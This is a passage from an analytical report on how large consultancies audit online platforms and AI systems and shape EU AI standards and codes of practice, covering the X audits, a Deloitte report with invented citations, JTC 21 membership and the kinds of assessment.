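FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation and advertising contributed to those risks. X claimed to have a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but failed to produce it. Under its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, X leaves more borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a protection, when leaving the posts up could also cause harm.

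X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these duties, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law. It then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on ten provisions under investigation, including the ones on which FTI had been most critical. BDO's other conclusions were all positive or positive with comments.

The two auditors also differed on whether X was keeping the documents behind its risk assessments, which the law requires it to do for at least three years. FTI could not verify that it was. BDO wrote that it had "ascertained that the risk assessment was preserved at least three (3) years". The EU had placed X under these rules only in April 2023, little more than two years before BDO's report, so BDO probably checked a retention policy.

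Changing auditors is legal, and nobody has published evidence that X asked BDO for a gentler report. But X could predict that a member of the European Contact Group would withhold conclusions, and every auditor can see the risk of losing a critical client. The case is weaker evidence about how to test an algorithm, because FTI also worked largely from X's documents, and X may simply have complied less than other platforms.

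In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data. BDO had reached no conclusion on the archive.

### Negative opinions and missing benchmarks

The auditors can reply that they were not lenient. In the first round, every platform except Wikipedia received a negative conclusion on at least one duty. In the second round, KPMG counted 19 negative overall opinions among 23 reports.

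These totals make the results look worse than they are, because one negative conclusion makes the whole opinion negative. Only 6% of the second-round conclusions on individual duties were negative, down from 11%. X received a negative overall opinion without a single negative conclusion, because of the provisions BDO had left out.

The auditors were strictest on duties that are easy to check. In the second round, 43% of reports contained a negative conclusion on whether platforms promptly told people what they had decided about reported content and how to appeal, compared with about 5% on whether platforms had properly assessed their risks to society. No auditor gave a negative conclusion on the duties specific to recommender systems. KPMG describes this as a marked improvement, but it audits platforms itself, and better documentation could produce the same result.

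There were exceptions. One auditor objected that a platform's endless scrolling and time-limited offers were manipulative design, which required judging the product and its effect on people.

The firms' better defence is that the law gave them few benchmarks. It does not define words such as "timely" or "frequently", and Deloitte found that platforms interpreted terms differently. Facebook, for example, allowed itself 72 hours for a "timely" decision on a complaint. The Commission told auditors to base their criteria on the platforms' own benchmarks. If a platform met a benchmark that the auditor disliked, the auditor was supposed to give a positive conclusion with comments.

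So the Commission is partly to blame for audits in which platforms help set the test. But the auditors could have used those comments to say that a benchmark was too weak, and Holznagel found no such criticism in EY's report on Facebook.

### Deloitte's review of an Australian welfare system

Deloitte's Australian firm looked much more closely at a working system in 2025. The government paid it A$440,000 for an assurance review of software that automatically penalises people on welfare who miss appointments or other obligations. Deloitte found defects that mattered to people who could lose their income, and that a review of policies alone might have missed.

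The published report also cited works that did not exist. Deloitte had used generative AI and had trained its staff. The client had agreed to the use of AI to analyse code, which is a different task from finding academic sources.

In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte said it had reviewed the outputs. In its apology of 14 October, it said staff had not followed the proper review process. Both statements could be true if someone had read the text without looking up the references, but the letter was much more reassuring than the facts justified. Deloitte refunded part of its fee.

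The invented references show how little the existence of a control can prove, though the software defects could still be real. Someone who asked Deloitte for evidence of staff training, client consent and a review procedure could have found all three and still missed the problem, which looking up the references would have exposed.

In 2026 there were also reports of false citations in publications from EY, KPMG and PwC. GPTZero, which found many of them, sells detection software and benefits from the publicity, but anyone can check whether a cited work exists.

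## How the firms shape AI rules and company practice

The platform auditors could fairly complain that the law gave them few benchmarks. Committees are now writing benchmarks for AI systems, and staff from Deloitte and EY sit on one of the most important committees.

### The committee that writes the EU's AI standards

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as the bank's credit model, but states many of them in general terms. For example, the risk that remains after a company takes precautions must be "acceptable", but the Act does not specify how much bias that allows. Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. The European Commission asks European standards bodies to write them, reviews the result and publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. The law then presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

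The European Ombudsman's September 2025 letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, says that following a harmonised standard can in practice be a company's only way to demonstrate compliance. Private organisations write these standards, but the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that they "form part of EU law".

The European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to develop standards for the AI Act. Experts on their joint committee, JTC 21, draft standards on subjects such as risk management and human oversight, and delegations from national standards bodies vote on the drafts.

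The committee does not publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 of them from LinkedIn and other public pages. The group's *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025, counted 54 from companies and 24 from consultancies, together 55% of those identified. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Deloitte and EY each had several members.

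The count is only a rough guide. It relied mostly on people's own online profiles, and the group could not confirm every membership. The European Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200. If the total was exactly 200 and the group classified its 143 correctly, companies and consultancies could have held anywhere from 39% to 68% of the places, depending on who the other 57 were. But the Commission acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry "still represents the majority of participants" and called this a natural feature of highly technical work.

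A year later the European Commission gave the Ombudsman a different count, citing a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the committee's experts. Both counts could be right if they used different categories, since a self-employed consultant might be classed as an "independent" in one and as a consultancy in the other. Outsiders can't easily check, because the questionnaire results are on a platform that requires a login.

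Without the consultants, companies made up only 38% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found, so whether business had a majority depends on whom the consultants were speaking for.

### Consultants with unnamed clients

Consultants on the committee do not have to say publicly who is paying them. Speakers at meetings are identified only by name and country. People involved in the process told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies pay consultants to join national standards bodies in countries where the companies have no office. One anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries making very similar arguments, and said they all had the same line manager. Corporate Europe Observatory did not identify a consultancy that had done this, and it offered no evidence that Deloitte or EY had argued for a hidden client.

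Suppose a Deloitte expert argues that developers should document how they looked for bias, and opposes a numerical limit on how much error rates can differ between groups. The expert may have a good reason, since a limit that suits loans could be useless for medical scans. But a software company that pays Deloitte may prefer the less strict rule, and Deloitte can earn money by helping clients write the documents. The other members could judge the argument better if they knew about both interests.

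Deloitte has mixed interests, because a stricter standard would also bring it compliance work. Publishing the whole client list of a firm that size wouldn't help much. It would be enough to require each expert to name any client that pays for their time on the committee or has told them what to argue.

The Commission's case for industry involvement is partly convincing. Engineers who build AI know which tests are practical, and private companies will be the main users of the standards. Consumer groups and trade unions also take part in the drafting, and a small-business organisation leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. But these organisations have no vote and much less money than the companies. The European Trade Union Confederation gets an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards.

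The Commission avoided one obvious conflict of interest. It had previously used EY to assess draft standards, but people from EY were now helping to write the AI standards. The Commission confirmed that EY would not assess those and assigned the review to its own staff.

### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

KPMG's certificate and the certification that PwC Canada sells are both based on the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. An expert who worked on both the international and European standards told Corporate Europe Observatory that large American technology companies pushed to reuse ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act's rules on quality management.

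Other experts objected that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act regulates products. "Risk" also means risk to the organisation in the standard, but risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights in the Act. If the bank's model refuses loans to 500 reliable borrowers, the bank could record the risk to itself as lost interest and some bad publicity, but under the Act it has to consider the effects on the borrowers.

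The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. The objections succeeded despite industry's heavy representation, though the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is some evidence that a company runs its AI in an orderly way, but the company still needs something else to show that it meets the requirement.

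Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 about secrecy and industry dominance in the standards work. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. The Commission replied that it had no documents showing whom the experts worked for, because the committee's platform records only the national body that appointed each one. It also argued that releasing minutes and other preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that a draft has no legal effect until the Commission publishes its reference.

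The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho still encouraged it to press those bodies to be more transparent. The finding concerns the Commission's supervision, so it does not judge the conduct of any consultant on the committee.

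### Accenture's subsidiary and the EU code of practice

Accenture was involved in EU rulemaking in a different way. The Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft a voluntary code of practice that would help developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, comply with the AI Act. The experts were also to gather comments through workshops and plenary sessions.

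Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission's AI Office also awarded a contract for drafting support to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Centre for European Policy Studies (a Brussels think tank) and Intellera, an Italian consultancy in the Accenture group. Intellera was therefore a supporting contractor, not one of the code's appointed drafters. Such a contractor can still have influence if, for example, it summarises hundreds of comments and decides which objections to put first. Kroet did not report which tasks Intellera performed or identify any passage it changed.

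In June 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, prepared a complaint to the Ombudsman about the contract. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. The groups based their case against Intellera on its parent company, which earns billions from deploying AI.

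The Commission's tender barred contractors with conflicting interests "which may negatively affect the contract performance". The campaigners argued for a stricter standard, under which any vested commercial interest would disqualify a bidder. Their concern was reasonable, since Accenture works with OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the code covers, and would benefit if those models reached its clients quickly and cheaply. But Accenture could also benefit from a demanding code, which would give its clients better information about the models they buy. The campaigners therefore identified a commercial interest but did not show whether it would have made the code weaker or stricter.

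Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported the groups' claim that the Commission had not answered follow-up questions about their earlier investigation. The Commission had denied a separate charge that technology companies had more access to the drafting than others. Kroet's article is evidence only of an allegation, because it contains no response from Accenture and appeared before the Ombudsman could have examined the complaint. Anjinho's decision of November 2026 does not settle the matter, because it concerned the other complaint, about standards.

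### What a maturity score measures

Few companies will comment on a draft standard, so most are more likely to come across the firms' ideas in a questionnaire or a maturity score.

The first service the bank bought was EY's readiness assessment. A client can improve its rating by adopting a policy, setting up a committee, training staff and vetting suppliers. None of the six areas EY rates directly measures how often the credit model refuses people who would have repaid.

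Suppose a bank's lending model refuses 12% of reliable applicants from one district and 6% of those from elsewhere. After a year of work, the bank has risen from the lowest maturity level almost to the highest, but the refusal rates haven't changed. The score may accurately describe the bank's management, but the applicants are no better off. A small lender with no AI committee could score badly and still treat people more fairly if one careful employee checked the refusals every month and had the model corrected.

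There is a good case for measuring management anyway. A bank that has no list of its models can't test them all, and a problem may go unfixed if nobody is responsible for it. Some failures are too rare to show up in a year of results. But a maturity score is misleading if the bank presents it to customers as evidence of fair lending.

Accenture's scale has a similar weakness. Even if its responsible AI "pioneers" earned the extra revenue that executives predicted, that would not show their systems had harmed fewer people.

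The firms also influence how companies think about AI by publishing many reports on it. In their master's thesis, *Analyzing the themes of Artificial Intelligence as framed by the Big Four*, Bruno and Skoglund (2024) examined 25 of these documents and found twelve recurring themes. The firms presented AI as a source of productivity and competitive advantage, tied ethics to transparency, accountability and trust, and described regulation as complex and changing. Regulation is in fact complex, but a manager who accepts the firms' account has reason both to buy AI and to hire a consultant to control it.

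The thesis covers what the firms wrote, not what their clients did afterwards. To find out whether responsible AI programmes work, researchers could compare wrongful refusals before and after at banks that bought one and at similar banks that did not. The firms are well placed to help, because they already assess many clients and could ask them to share anonymous results.

### The accountants' case for better assessments

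The firms have a serious answer to complaints that their checks are vague or superficial. EY's *AI assessments*, a paper written with the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) and produced in collaboration with the International Federation of Accountants, argues that many assessments fail because nobody has defined what they should examine or how. Words such as "fairness" mislead unless someone defines them, and a favourable result can go out of date as a model's behaviour changes. The federation's chief executive, Lee White, writes in the foreword that the work "must be more than checklists".

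The paper separates three kinds of assessment that buyers often confuse. Applied to the bank's credit model, they would work as follows.

| Assessment | Question | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Does the bank have suitable policies, processes and people to manage the model? | Whether the model treats applicants fairly |
| Conformity | Does the model comply with the relevant law or standard? | Whether the law or standard demands enough |
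| Performance | Are the model's predictions accurate, reliable and free of discrimination? | Whether the bank will act if they get worse |

If every report had to state which of these questions it answered, customers would be much less likely to mistake a review of committees for a test of a model. The paper also helps explain the platform audits, since it gives the Digital Services Act as an example of a law whose assessments cover governance and control processes. That supports the auditors' defence that they did what the law required, but it also supports much of the critics' description.

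New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of automated hiring tools. The audits examine a tool's results rather than the employer's policies, by calculating selection or scoring rates for groups defined by characteristics such as sex and race. For example, if a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 60% of the men's. This calculation doesn't show whether the tool picks capable workers, so it can't replace a full performance assessment.

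EY and its partners advise business leaders to choose the "most appropriate" type of assessment and to decide whether an outsider should carry it out. They do not recommend that high-risk systems always undergo performance assessments. A bank that suspects its model is unfair could therefore choose a governance assessment and receive an accurate, favourable report without having the model's performance assessed.

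The paper says that assessors should be objective and able to show that they have no conflicts of interest. Its recommendations do not cover who should choose and pay the assessor, or whether a firm that sells AI deployment should also sell assessments. It offers the accountants' international ethics code as a model for professional accountability. Adopting it would raise the standard for careless operators and also suit accountants, who already follow the code. Journalists and academics, who also audit AI systems, would have to adapt to rules written for another profession.

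The paper also recommends that governments adopt assessment standards that are compatible across borders where practical, and help the market develop enough qualified assessors. Shared methods would make results easier to compare and save companies from paying for several versions of the same test, but they would also spread any mistake in the method. The paper's case study applies an international assurance standard to ISO/IEC 42001, so an auditor could follow it correctly and still use a definition of risk that the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act.
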